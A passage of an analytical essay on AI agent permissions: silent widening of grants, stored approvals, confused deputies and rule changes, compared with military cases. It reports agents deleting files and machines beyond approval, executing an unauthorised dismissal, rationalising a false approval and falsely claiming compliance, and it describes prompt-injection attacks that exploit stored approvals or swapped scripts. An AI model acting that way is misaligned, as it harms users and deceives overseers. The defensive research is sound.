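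The July deletions and this warning involve different problems, although The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* connects them. The virtual machines are a clear case of silent widening, because Sol treated permission to delete three machines as covering three others. If Sottiaux is right about the home directories, Sol deleted documents by mistake rather than by stretching its permission, and full access allowed the mistake to cause a loss. Kudish's account has elements of both, since nobody asked for the cleanup and the path was wrong.

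A token that named the three machines would have stopped the substitution, but stopping the slip would have required a sandbox or a check on what a command is about to delete. OpenAI had added such a check to Codex by August, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, was significantly less likely to take destructive actions in browsing and office work.

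Sol's record here is worse than in the MasDrift tests, where teams of Sol agents almost never exceeded their authority. One reason may be that those tests were run with reasoning off. OpenAI suspects that the overreach comes partly from Sol's persistence at its highest reasoning settings.

### The confused deputy

Unneeded access also lets other people turn an agent into a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone else's purpose. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler that had permission to write in a system folder, where it recorded usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same folder. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the name of the billing file as the destination. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

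The compiler had two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and no way to mark which applied to which file. A safer compiler would have opened the output file with the user's permission and used its own only for the statistics.

A payment agent that changes a supplier's stored bank details to match a forged invoice is also a confused deputy. The forger doesn't have permission to edit the company's supplier list, but the agent does, and the bank receives a valid token from it. An agent without that permission can't make the change, however convincing the invoice is.

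### Approvals that outlive their reason

Coding agents often ask before they run a risky command, and many can remember the answer so they don't have to ask again. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what eight such agents store. Four of them turn an approval into a rule that lets later actions run without another prompt. To see how far these rules reach, the researchers ran up to 64 ordinary tasks, then counted how many new actions that would otherwise have needed approval went ahead without it.

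| Agent | What a stored approval covers | New actions allowed after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | Any use of the same tool | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | Any command with the same first word | 84% |
| Codex | Any command with the same opening words | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command, in the same project | 11% |

Goose reached 100 percent after a single task. In Gemini CLI, when a user approves `chmod 644 note.txt`, which sets who may read and change that one file, the software stores a rule that also allows `chmod` on other files.

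Zhang and colleagues then tested whether attackers could benefit. They used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in which hidden instructions try to make an agent do something harmful, with 508 attack cases and six models. Stored approvals covered any later use of the same tool, as in Goose. The researchers chose the earlier, innocent tasks without checking whether the resulting approvals would help the attack. They split the chance of a successful attack into three parts:

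P(success) = P(attempt) × P(no question asked, given an attempt) × P(harm, given that the action ran)

With no approvals from earlier tasks, GPT-4.1 attempted the harmful action in 36.8 percent of cases, and the software stopped it every time. After 64 tasks the figures were

0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687 = 0.279

so the attack succeeded in 27.9 percent of cases. The model was only slightly more willing than before. Nearly all of the change came from the middle term, which depends on the stored approvals and not on the model. The success rate reached 35.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 23.7 percent for Qwen3-14B and 11.4 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It stayed at or near zero for Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5, which hardly ever attempted the harmful action.

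The starting rate is zero partly because the software was designed to withhold every action that needed a new approval, as though the user always refused. Real users would approve some harmful requests, so old approvals probably make less difference in practice than these figures suggest.

Narrower approvals made attacks much less likely to succeed. When a stored approval covered only the same action on the same object, such as emailing one particular address, attacks on the four previously vulnerable models succeeded in 1.2 to 3.9 percent of cases. When approvals expired at the end of each task, no attacks succeeded, but the user had to approve the same routine action in every new task.

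Even an approval that applies only to an exactly matching command can be unsafe, because the same command can later do something different. A user might approve running a script called `runner.py`, and an attacker might later replace its contents. Zhang and colleagues tested the real Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose in 55 cases, swapping the program, script, software library or settings behind an approved command. Earlier approvals raised the attackers' success rate by 24.9 percentage points on average, with the largest increase in Goose and the smallest in Codex. The researchers chose cases where a substitution was possible and would take effect, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary users are exposed.

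### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

An agent can also reach a forbidden result through steps that are each within its grant. It may be allowed to read a confidential file and to email a customer, but by doing both it can leak the file. *Bounded Agents* treats this as a confused-deputy problem spread over several actions, and tries to contain it with session budgets and limits on combinations of actions.

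One budget covers potential damage. The company gives each resource *r* a score from 0 to 1, written blast(*r*), for the harm its misuse could do. An agent may use the resource only if

blast(*r*) ≤ *β* − *u*

where *β* is the agent's ceiling and *u* is the amount already used. A sub-agent inherits its parent's *u* and a ceiling no higher than its parent's. If the ceiling is 1.0 and the orchestrator has used 0.6, a sub-agent can't touch a database with a score of 0.5. Handing work on therefore doesn't reset the count.

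A budget limits the total but doesn't recognise a dangerous pair. For that, each grant carries a list *X* of pairs of action types that may not occur in the same session. A gateway outside the model records the set *H* of types the session has already used, and refuses a new action of type *t* if

{*t*, *h*} ∈ *X* for some *h* in *H*

The list *X* of forbidden pairs can only grow at each handoff, so a sub-agent inherits every pair on it. The gateway can also forbid longer sequences. For example, an agent might read a secret file, copy it into a new document and send that document to a colleague. Even if no forbidden pair covers these steps, a rule against taking all three in that order stops the agent.

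To test the gateway without relying on the model's good behaviour, the researcher inserted the attacker's tool call into AgentDojo runs just after the agent's first legitimate step. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, the gateway stopped every attempt to send data or money out, most of which had succeeded without it. The success rate of attacks that altered records, such as calendar entries or scheduled payments, fell from 90.5 to 12.1 percent. The attacks that still succeeded mostly looked like the user's own task. If the user has asked for a calendar entry, a rule about action types can't distinguish the attacker's entry from the right one.

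The protection depends on which pairs are on the list. In InjecAgent, another set of attacks, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9 percent succeeded once the researcher removed one pair. Even the full list failed to stop 60.4 percent of the 510 attacks meant to do direct harm, because those attacks needed only one permitted action.

The limits also blocked legitimate work. With the gateway in place, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points, even with a simulated user approving high-impact actions. Without those approvals, it fell by 13.9 points.

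In the supplier payments example, the company could forbid any session that both changes a supplier's bank details and drafts a payment. This would stop an agent from changing an account number to match a forged invoice and then drafting the transfer. But the rule doesn't distinguish between suppliers, so a legitimate correction for one would block the drafts for all the others in that session. An attacker could also have the details changed on Monday and wait for Tuesday's payment run, because each session starts with an empty history. In the paper's tests, an attack split over two sessions got through.

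### MacArthur and the border provinces

In autumn 1950 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea, used a broad message from one superior to set aside a specific limit from others. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had told him on 27 September that, "as a matter of policy", only Korean ground troops were to enter the North Korean province bordering the Soviet Union and the area along the Chinese border in Manchuria. The US Army's official history of the war's first year, reproduced by Korean War Online, quotes the instruction.

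Two days later George Marshall, the secretary of defense, told MacArthur in a personal message to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically to proceed north of the 38th parallel", the line that had divided the two Koreas. Marshall was responding to a report that South Korean divisions would halt at the parallel. Officials in Washington feared that an announced halt would force an awkward vote at the United Nations on whether to cross.

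On 24 October MacArthur ordered his commanders to drive north with all their forces and lifted the restriction on non-Korean troops, which he told them had existed only because the enemy might surrender. The Joint Chiefs objected that the order conflicted with their instruction and asked for an explanation. MacArthur replied that South Korean troops weren't strong enough to do the job alone. He said the Chiefs had described their instruction as policy and as open to modification, and that Marshall's message gave him the latitude he needed. He added that he had covered the subject with President Truman on Wake Island.

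MacArthur's reading has some support. Marshall was senior to the Joint Chiefs and wrote after them, and "unhampered" is a strong word. But Marshall was writing about crossing the parallel, far to the south, and didn't mention the border provinces. Lawyers usually presume that a later general rule leaves an earlier specific one in place, which would have kept the restriction in force here. MacArthur also gave his commanders a reason unrelated to Marshall.

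The Joint Chiefs let the order stand, so the widening was no longer silent. People entitled to forbid it knew about it and chose not to. Korean War Online records that the advance continued even as evidence of Chinese intervention mounted at the end of October.

The Chiefs were more careful on 6 November, when MacArthur wanted to bomb near the Chinese border. Their telegram, in the State Department's published records, allowed him to attack targets that included the Korean end of the bridges over the Yalu, the border river, but only if he still found the bombing essential to the safety of his forces when the message arrived. It expressly excluded dams and power plants on the river. It would have been hard for a commander to read this message as permitting more than the Chiefs intended.

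### Plausible requests against a standing policy

Agents doing office work face a similar conflict when a new email contradicts an old policy. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated companies with email, chat and files, where they were told to follow a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Each of its 65 tasks had its own version of the rules, and programs checked whether the agent had done what the handbook required and avoided what it forbade. In July 2026 the best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every requirement in 36.2 percent of runs.

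That score includes every kind of mistake, so it doesn't measure how often agents exceed their authority. The researchers' analysis of failed runs is more useful here, though they don't count how often each type of failure occurred. In one recurring type, the agent let a plausible request override the handbook.

In one task, the handbook said that dismissing an employee required written authorisation from one of two named people. A vice president who wasn't one of the two emailed an order to dismiss someone at once. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run the researchers examined. It revoked the employee's access, requested final pay and announced the departure to colleagues. In one run it searched for the written authorisation, found none and went ahead anyway. The agent had looked up the limit, so the limit hadn't been lost in a handoff or a summary.

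In another task, the handbook required a manager to approve certain items above $5,000. A junior analyst had approved his own $7,500 expense. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had posted the approval, then reasoned its way to the false conclusion that the analyst was the company's finance controller and accepted the approval.

Some new messages do change an agent's instructions, so it can't ignore them all. In a third task, the handbook's author changed the procedure by email, and the user had said that her emails took precedence. An agent that stuck to the handbook would have failed. An agent therefore has to check whether the sender may change this particular limit, and then whether the message does change it. The vice president's email fails the first check. Marshall could certainly have lifted the restriction in Korea, so the argument there is about whether his message did.

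The comparison is limited because MacArthur wanted to advance and had a motive to read Marshall generously, whereas GPT-5.5 had no stake in the dismissal. Panavas and colleagues suggest that a handbook is only one source among many for a model, and that its influence fades as newer messages arrive. They recommend enforcing the most important rules with software outside the model. For the dismissal, the personnel system could prevent an account from being closed until one of the two named people has signed.

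### General Lavelle's air strikes

Superiors can also encourage an action without putting permission in writing. In late 1971 American aircraft over North Vietnam operated under a rule called *protective reaction*, which let crews attack air defences only if the defences had fired on them or turned radar against them. General John Lavelle, who commanded the Seventh Air Force, thought the rule had become dangerous. North Vietnam had linked its radars, so a missile site could prepare to fire while its own radar gave crews little warning. Lavelle argued that with the radars linked, the defences were always reacting to his aircraft.

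Between November 1971 and March 1972, Lavelle's crews flew planned strikes and reported them as protective reaction. The Air Force later counted 28 such missions. After a raid in January, Lavelle heard that the crew had reported no enemy reaction, and he told his staff that they could not report that. The instruction passed down to the wing that flew the missions, where crews began to invent enemy fire and the details that the report forms required. Sergeant Lonnie Franks, who worked in intelligence at the wing's base in Thailand, wrote to a senator about the false reports. The Air Force investigated and removed Lavelle, who retired as a major general, two grades below his previous rank.

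Lavelle told Congress that his superiors had encouraged him to read the rules liberally. By his account, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had done so in person in December 1971. Senior officers denied authorising the strikes. In 2007 Laird confirmed in a letter to *Air Force Magazine* that he had told Lavelle to take a liberal view of protective reaction.

The magazine had just published an article by Aloysius and Patrick Casey about President Nixon's secret White House recordings. On 3 February 1972, Nixon told the American ambassador to South Vietnam to pass on that protective reaction should include "preventive reaction", meaning crews could attack missile sites without waiting for them to fire. In June, after the affair became public, Nixon told his adviser Henry Kissinger that he didn't want Lavelle to become a scapegoat, but later that month he told reporters that removing Lavelle had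 been proper.

People still disagree about who was to blame. An Air Force board that corrects service records concluded that Lavelle had authority for the strikes and had not ordered the false reports. In 2010 President Obama nominated him for posthumous restoration to four-star rank, but the Senate Armed Services Committee questioned the evidence and the nomination lapsed. The recording doesn't settle the matter, because Nixon spoke about three months after the first strikes, too late to have authorised them, and he was talking about missile sites, while Lavelle's crews also hit other targets such as airfields. Laird's letter is better evidence for Lavelle, but a "liberal" reading of a rule against striking first could mean many things. Lavelle's remark about the reports is also ambiguous. He said he meant that the radar counted as a reaction, not that crews should make up gunfire.

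Crews filed false reports partly because the encouragement was kept informal. The written rule still prohibited the strikes, so an honest report would have recorded a violation. If Laird or Nixon had changed the rule, crews could have reported the strikes truthfully.

A user's general encouragement may affect agents in a similar way. OpenAI observed that Sol's overreach could be more pronounced when the system message emphasised persistence, but it published no rates for this effect. An operator who writes "keep going until the job is done" has granted no new permission, but the agent may act as though it had one. Such a message leaves a record, which a conversation in Saigon might not.

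Agents also give misleading reports. Panavas and colleagues found that nearly every failed run ended with a confident claim to have followed the handbook. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request based on a laboratory result that was one day too old. It never opened the result, yet it reported that it had handled the case strictly by the rules. Lavelle's crews knew that the enemy fire was invented, whereas the model's claim may simply have been a mistake, but either report would misinform a supervisor who relied on it.

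### Interrogation rules that travelled

A rule can be valid where someone issued it but have no authority in the next place that adopts it. In December 2002 US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved harsh interrogation techniques for the prison at Guantanamo Bay, including stress positions and the use of detainees' fear of dogs. He withdrew the approval six weeks later, and in April 2003 he approved a different list of 24 techniques for use only at Guantanamo. The US government held that prisoners there didn't have the full protection of the Geneva Conventions, but it accepted that the Conventions applied in Iraq.

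A Senate Armed Services Committee inquiry, completed in 2008, traced how the techniques spread. Interrogators in Afghanistan learned of the December approval within weeks, and a special operations unit there drew on it for its own policy. A similar unit preparing to operate in Iraq obtained that policy before the invasion, changed the letterhead and adopted the text. Captain Carolyn Wood, who had led interrogators in Afghanistan, went on to Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq and in summer 2003 proposed rules based on the special operations policy. Around the start of September, Major General Geoffrey Miller, the commander at Guantanamo, brought the April list to Iraq as a possible model, though he reportedly pointed out that the Geneva Conventions applied there.

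On 14 September 2003 Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, the senior commander in Iraq, signed a memorandum on interrogation. An independent panel under James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, reported in 2004 that the memorandum allowed a dozen techniques beyond those in the Army's field manual, five of them also beyond those approved for Guantanamo. Central Command, the headquarters above Sanchez, objected. On 12 October 2003 he replaced the memorandum with a more restrictive one.

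The new memorandum also caused problems because it included guidance from the 1987 edition of the field manual, which the Army had since replaced, that interrogators should appear to control a detainee's food, clothing and shelter. The panel found that the shifting policies left soldiers confused about what they were allowed to do, and that the Guantanamo techniques had spread to places where they were "neither limited nor safeguarded".

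Sanchez signed the September memorandum and believed that a commander in his position had the power to sign it, which means that part of the growth was not silent. The earlier steps fit the term better, because a unit that copies another unit's policy gets an official-looking document without the decision that once justified it.

The inquiries disagreed about the consequences. Vice Admiral Albert Church's 2005 review acknowledged that techniques had spread but found no link between the approved policies and the abuse of detainees. The Senate committee concluded that Rumsfeld's approval had contributed to abuse in Afghanistan and Iraq as well as at Guantanamo. The Schlesinger panel and later inquiries agreed that much of what guards photographed at Abu Ghraib went beyond anything in the memoranda. The evidence that the rules spread is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much of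 the abuse they caused.

Software can carry a permission to a new setting without anyone copying it. Zhang and colleagues found that when a user makes an approval permanent, Codex saves the approved opening of the command to a file that it loads in every later session. The file doesn't record the project, the task or the reason, so if the user later opens a stranger's project, a command with the same opening can run there without new approval. Captain Wood, by contrast, had to propose her rules to someone who could have asked whether they suited Iraq. OpenCode avoids this particular problem by limiting each approval to the project where the user gave it.

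## Issuing a change so that everyone knows which rules are in force

Even when a user or commander has full authority to change the rules, some of those doing the work may keep using the old version. Armies face this problem whenever a plan changes after units have started to carry it out. A full operation order can be very long, so headquarters usually sends a *fragmentary order*, which states only what differs from the base order. The US Army's format keeps the five headings of a full order (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal), and the writer puts either new information or "no change" under each. Readers can then tell whether part of the order is unchanged or part of the message was lost.

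Fragmentary orders are quick to write and read, but a unit needs all of them. If *R*₀ is the base order and Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on are the changes, the order in force after *n* changes is

*R*ₙ = *R*₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

where + means "as amended by". A unit that never received Δ₂ may have the wrong order however carefully it applies Δ₃. Headquarters can avoid this by sending the whole of *R*ₙ every time, at the cost of a longer message. Numbering helps with either method, since a unit that receives message 5 straight after message 3 knows it has missed one. But a unit whose last message was number 3 can't tell from the number whether a fourth exists.

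### Request, authorisation and implementation

For rules of engagement, Cole and colleagues recommend sending the whole list. Their handbook describes three kinds of message. A commander who wants to add, modify or cancel a rule sends a *request*, explaining why the change is necessary and what will happen if it is refused. A higher headquarters replies with an *authorisation*, which may grant or refuse the request. The commander then sends the units an *implementation* message, which may add restrictions or withhold a rule that the headquarters has authorised. A ship's captain therefore can't assume that a rule is available just because the headquarters has approved it.

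All three messages have a serial number and the same five paragraphs. The right-hand column shows the authorisation from the handbook's sample sanctions operation, issued after warships from neighbouring Bravo started harassing the force.

| Field | What it contains | Sample authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | The message's place in the sequence | Serial One |
| Paragraph 1 | Background and justification | Answers a request for new rules to counter Bravo's interference |
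| Paragraph 2 | New rules, in full | Force, including deadly force, to counter force used to interfere with the mission |
| Paragraph 3 | Earlier rules now cancelled | None |
| Paragraph 4 | Earlier rules still in force, in full | Eight rules, including those on self-defence, warning shots and boarding |
| Paragraph 5 | Remarks | No entry into Bravo's waters for now |

Paragraphs 2 and 4 make up the complete current list, so a commander needs to keep only the latest message. Writing the rules out in full also limits the damage from clerical errors, and the sample messages contain two. The authorisation's background paragraph refers to the approval of rule 20C, but the new rule in paragraph 2 is numbered 20D. A reader can tell which rule the sender meant only because the message includes the rule's full text. The sample implementation message also has the subject line of an authorisation,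 so a clerk who filed by subject line would end up with two different authorisations numbered one.

The format has no field for when a change takes effect or for acknowledging it. Military messages normally carry the time of sending, but that doesn't settle whether a boarding was within the rules if it happened after the message was sent but before the ship received it. Without acknowledgements, the commander doesn't know which ships are still using the previous list.

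A rule on the list may also be unavailable at a given moment. Disabling fire is in paragraph 4, but the commander may approve it for a single case or a set period, by whatever means is quickest, with formal confirmation later. A captain reading the latest message would see that the rule exists and who controls it, but not whether the commander approved its use an hour ago.

### Finding the current rules

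*Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in the *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, lists "determining the current ROE" first among an American military lawyer's four main tasks. The lawyer starts with the standing rules on self-defence, then adds the rules for the type of operation, the regional commander's rules, the rules for the particular mission, and finally any messages that have arrived since the mission began.

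The last of these is the hardest to keep up with, because the rules may change often in the first few days. The chapter advises lawyers to have the operations centre bring them every ROE message as soon as it arrives. They should still search the message traffic from time to time for any they missed, and ask lawyers at higher headquarters what changes are coming. The regional commands' websites hold current rules alongside superseded and cancelled ones, so finding a document there doesn't prove it is in force.

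The chapter also suggests two ways to replace soldiers' pocket cards when the rules change. Commanders can print the new card in a different colour, then collect and destroy the old ones, or they can put an "as of" date on every card. Colour lets a sergeant spot an outdated card at a glance. A date shows which of two cards is newer, but a soldier with only one card can't tell from its date whether a newer one exists, and neither can an agent that finds a dated policy in a shared folder.

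### Two cards in Beirut

In 1983 American marines were in Beirut as part of a multinational peacekeeping force. In April a truck bomb killed 17 Americans at the US embassy. The marines guarding the embassy had a Blue Card of rules, which specifically classed an attempt by a person or vehicle to breach the perimeter as a hostile act. The marines at Beirut's airport had a White Card without that provision.

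*Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (Martins, 1994) describes other instructions that the airport sentries had to follow. The White Card required a marine on guard to keep a loaded magazine in the rifle but no round in the chamber. Their commander, however, had forbidden sentries at interior posts to insert magazines, because an accidental shot might injure a civilian. The battalion was also supposed to be at its second-highest alert condition, which called for a search of every civilian vehicle entering the compound.

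At 6:20 on the morning of 23 October, a truck circled the car park outside the compound, broke through the wire and drove at the marines' headquarters. The two sentries nearest its path had no magazines in their rifles. One loaded and chambered a round but didn't fire. The explosion killed 241 Americans.

A Defense Department commission under Admiral Robert Long concluded that the rules had "contributed to a mind-set that detracted from the readiness" of the marines. It believed the rules had conditioned marines at the airport to respond less aggressively to unusual vehicles than marines at the embassy. The commission also blamed the emphasis on peacekeeping in the mission statement, poor intelligence about terrorists, and the failure to spread the troops out as the political situation worsened.

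Better rules would probably not have saved most of the victims. The commission thought the bomb was so large that it would probably have caused major damage and many casualties even if it had exploded in the road, some 330 feet from the building. Beirut is better evidence of how rules become inconsistent. Having two cards was not necessarily a mistake, since an embassy and an airport can need different rules. But the April bombing was a warning to every American post in the city, and the rule issued in response covered only one of them. When the commander at the airport overrode part of the White Card, the marines there kept carrying the unchanged card.

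### Four rules that soldiers already know

Martins, then a US Army lawyer, thinks that sending out more and better cards won't solve this. He thinks American ground forces treat rules of engagement as legislation, writing a new text for each new problem. Commanders have many reasons to add rules but few to remove them, so old rules remain as one commander replaces another, and some of them conflict. Even the basic right of self-defence varied across the standing rules of the four units Martins compares. One unit's rules mention returning fire but not an imminent attack, and the other three cover an imminent attack in three different ways.

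He would have every soldier learn four permanent rules and practise them in realistic scenarios long before any deployment. The initials spell RAMP:

- Return fire with aimed fire.
- Anticipate attack, using force first only on clear signs of hostile intent.
- Measure the amount of force, if time allows.
- Protect only human life with deadly force, plus any property the commander designates.

Martins kept the list to four rules because people can hold only about five to nine items in working memory, and under stress they fall back on familiar patterns. A commander would change the rules by adding to one of the four. For instance, declaring an enemy force hostile changes only the second rule, allowing soldiers to attack that force on sight. For larger changes, each division would write and rehearse three alert conditions in advance.

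The change message becomes short, like a fragmentary order, and it amends rules that every soldier knows by heart. Martins supports the proposal with psychological research and past incidents, but not with a trial comparing RAMP with ordinary cards. He also accepts that longer written rules suit brigade commanders, who have staff to interpret them. Prepared alert conditions are no guarantee either, because the marines in Beirut had four.

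The argument applies more to an agent's language model than to the software around it. A program that checks each action against a list doesn't get confused under stress, so its list can be long and change every hour, but a model is more like the soldier. Chen's finding that summarising weakens company rules more than safety norms learned in training is roughly what Martins would expect. A company usually can't drill a model on its own rules, but it can keep a short standing policy in the system message and issue each day's changes as supplements.

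### Three messages to HMS Conqueror

After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, Britain declared a 200-nautical-mile exclusion zone around them. On 1 May the British submarine HMS Conqueror sighted the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano, which was sailing outside the zone with two destroyers. The rules of engagement did not allow Conqueror to attack it there.

Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the British task force, wanted that changed. The government's explanation to Parliament was that an Argentine aircraft carrier seemed to be approaching from the north while the Belgrano closed in from the south (Hansard, 1982). Woodward feared that Conqueror would lose the cruiser when it crossed the shallow Burdwood Bank. According to a first-person account in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Decision to sink the Belgrano*, ministers had already changed the rules to deal with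 the carrier, but a submarine had then lost track of it.

Woodward didn't wait for an answer. The Belgrano Inquiry, a campaign website, gives the times for the morning of 2 May, shown here in British time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:00 | Woodward orders Conqueror to sink the Belgrano |
| 08:30 | The Belgrano reverses course towards home |
| 10:15 | Naval headquarters at Northwood, near London, tells Conqueror not to attack |
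| 12:45 or 13:15 | Ministers approve the rule change |
| About 20:00 | Conqueror torpedoes the Belgrano |

The sinking killed 323 people. The earlier time for the ministers' decision comes from the prime minister's office, whose record is listed in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* archive. The later time comes from the Belgrano Inquiry.

Woodward had no authority to give the 08:00 order, because Conqueror took its orders from Northwood and only ministers could widen the rules. If the submarine had obeyed the latest message, it would have spent two and a quarter hours with apparent permission to sink the cruiser, although nobody entitled to give that permission had done so. A serial number wouldn't have helped, because the newest order can still be invalid. The recipient also has to check the sender's authority, as with the vice president's email ordering a dismissal.

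Accounts differ on who asked for the change. The official version names Woodward, and in Hansard (1984) a minister denies that Conqueror's captain requested it. According to The Independent's *Sinking the Belgrano*, Admiral Terence Lewin, the head of the armed forces, told ministers that the captain was seeking permission to attack. A written request, like the one in the Sanremo handbook, would name its sender. The Guardian reports that ministers made the decision in a 20-minute meeting at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, and that critics thought the navy had rushed them into it. A parliamentary committee later found legitimate military reasons for authorising the attack, according to a minister's summary in Hansard (1985).

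About seven hours passed between the decision and the attack, some spent getting the message through and some preparing to fire. Submarines can't receive signals continuously, so the navy repeated the order, and in Hansard (1984) a minister says it is impossible to tell how many times. To acknowledge an order, a submarine has to transmit, which can give away its position. Foreign Office officials suspected that the armed forces exaggerated when they said it took 12 hours to communicate with nuclear submarines. One official commented on the minute that "speed of transmission seems to vary in proportion to the aggressiveness of the instruction" (catalogued in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* papers).

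The Belgrano had turned for home more than four hours before ministers decided. The change, as Hansard (1985) describes it, permitted attacks on Argentine warships outside the zone, within certain geographical limits, so it applied whatever the cruiser's course. The government maintained that the ship had changed course many times that day and could have turned back. If ministers had wanted the permission to lapse when the ship withdrew, they would have had to make that a condition in the message, as the Joint Chiefs did when they let MacArthur bomb the Yalu bridges only if he still thought it essential.

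### Agents whose users change their minds

Changes made during a conversation usually reach an agent like fragmentary orders. The user says what is different, and the agent has to work out the full updated request. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well eight models do this.

They took tasks that a program or another model can grade, such as writing code, solving arithmetic problems, querying databases and choosing the right software function to call. They broke each task into a set *G* of separate requirements and turned it into a conversation in which a simulated user edits the set:

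add *g*: *G* becomes *G* ∪ {*g*}
delete *g*: *G* becomes *G* without *g*
replace *g* with *h*: *G* becomes *G* without *g*, plus *h*

Some outdated requirements were plausible values that the user later replaced, such as a programming language. Others were constraints that the user later withdrew. The researchers included a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade, so an agent couldn't follow it and still get full marks by luck. At the end, the user asked for the answer without restating the current requirements.

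When the models received the final request in a single message, they completed 58 to 64 percent of the 125 test tasks perfectly. In the conversations with the most changes, they completed 18 to 26 percent perfectly. Each model's score fell by 34 to 45 percentage points.

A model can make more mistakes in a long conversation even if nothing changes, so the researchers ran a control with one of the models, Qwen3.5-122B. It received the whole request at the start, then messages confirming that nothing had changed, until the conversation was as long as the one with edits. Scores run from 0 to 1 and include partial credit.

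| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The final request in one message | 0.778 |
| The final request, then "no change" messages | 0.734 |
| A request that changed along the way | 0.469 |

Length alone therefore explains little of the overall loss. Arithmetic is an exception. The model scored 0.667 on it in both long conversations, apparently because it committed to an answer too early. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since this model's average score for changing requests ranges from 0.23 to 0.47 across the paper's experiments.

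Some failures had causes other than obeying an old instruction. Agents often dropped a requirement when the user deleted it. In the function-calling tasks, a common mistake was to accept a new value but put it in the wrong place. In the supplier payments example, a user who types "make it 4,000 instead" might find the new amount entered for the wrong supplier.

Repeating the full request after it changed improved an agent's partial-credit score, which supports the Sanremo practice of sending the full list. In a further 100 tasks, the agent worked with simulated services such as deliveries and travel bookings. It scored 0.697 when the request stayed the same, 0.594 when it changed, and 0.720 when it changed and the user repeated the complete final request at the end. The agent completed 19 percent of the tasks perfectly in all three cases.

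However, a correct list of requirements only partly restored performance. On the original tasks at medium difficulty, giving Qwen the exact final requirements just before it answered raised its score from 0.367 to 0.549, closing about 44 percent of the gap to the single-message score. Its context window still contained the old conversation, including any plans and conclusions it had based on outdated requirements.

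Summarising the conversation helped little, perhaps because a summary can keep an old value next to its replacement. Two existing summarising tools scored 0.354 and 0.392. The researchers' own tool, StateForge, scored 0.467. It keeps a running list of active requirements and removes conclusions that depended on deleted ones. In a separate comparison, however, it did no better than a plain recap that used as much computing.

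Zhang and colleagues also describe InterruptBench and EvolIF, both from 2026. InterruptBench revises and retracts instructions while an agent is navigating websites, and EvolIF adds, deletes and modifies constraints over a conversation. All of these tests measure how well an agent understands what its user currently wants. They don't test a change in what an agent may do, or a change that has to pass through an orchestrator to reach the agent doing the work. The real problem is probably harder, since information can be lost in the handoffs along a chain as well as in the change itself.

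### A change record for the supplier payments

At 14:00 the user removes a supplier called Brandt. If the user types "leave out Brandt" and the orchestrator paraphrases it, the payment agent gets a fragmentary order with no number, no sender and no indication of which other instructions still apply. A more reliable record would have about eight fields.

| Field | Entry at 14:00 | What it prevents |
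|---|---|---|
| Number | Version 2, replacing version 1 | Mistaking an old message for a new one |
| Issuer | The user, with a digital signature | Obeying someone who may not make the change |
| Recipients | The orchestrator, both sub-agents and the service that checks payments | Updating some holders of the old rules but not others |
| Change | Remove Brandt from the permitted suppliers | Editing the wrong entry |
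| Work already done | Delete any draft to Brandt and recalculate the total | Leaving results that rest on the old list |
| Rules now in force | Draft payments to the suppliers listed here, up to 50,000 euros in total; send nothing before the user approves | Having to piece the rules together from several messages |
| Takes effect | 14:00 | Arguing later about a draft made at 14:10 |
| Acknowledgement | Each recipient replies with the version number it now holds | Assuming that silence means agreement |

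The surrounding software, not the model, should compare version numbers. If an agent holds version *v* and receives a valid record numbered *n*, then

*n* ≤ *v*: ignore it
*n* = *v* + 1: apply it
*n* > *v* + 1: apply the full list and ask for the missing records

The missing records still matter because the full list contains rules but not one-off instructions. Suppose the payment agent never receives version 2, and at 15:00 the user lowers the cap in version 3. The new list leaves Brandt out, so the agent will draft nothing more for Brandt, but version 3 contains no instruction to delete the draft it made at 13:50. Checking all existing drafts against each new list would also catch that draft.

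The version numbers work only if a single source issues them. The orchestrator should forward the user's record unaltered and put any restriction of its own in a separate message that cites the user's version 2, much as the Sanremo implementation message cites the authorisation behind it. The invoice agent has finished by 14:00 and may no longer exist, in which case the orchestrator has to correct the agent's supplier list.

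Unlike an army commander, the orchestrator can also stop the payment agent and start a fresh copy with version 2 as its only instructions. The scores above suggest that a model does better with a clean request than with a corrected one, though in those tests it had no half-finished work to take over. The new copy would first have to read the existing drafts from the bank's system.

Few users would fill in eight fields to drop one supplier, so the software has to build the record from the user's sentence. Mistakes are most likely at this step. "Leave out Brandt" could mean this week or permanently, and the company may have two suppliers with that name, so the user should see the new list before it goes out. After that, the user has to assume that the payment agent is still paying from the morning's list until it replies that it has version 2.

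## How fast a withdrawal of authority reaches the last agent

After a user withdraws authority, agents further down the chain can keep using it for a while, because a token is a stored copy of an earlier decision. When the bank accepts the payment agent's token at 14:10, it relies on what the user had decided when the issuing service created the token, perhaps that morning. The token's signature remains valid even if the user has changed their mind since then.

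Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares this to a problem in computer processors. Each core keeps its own copies of data it uses often. When one core changes a value, the other cores' copies are out of date until something discards or refreshes them. Parakhin applies four of the methods chip designers use for this problem to tokens.

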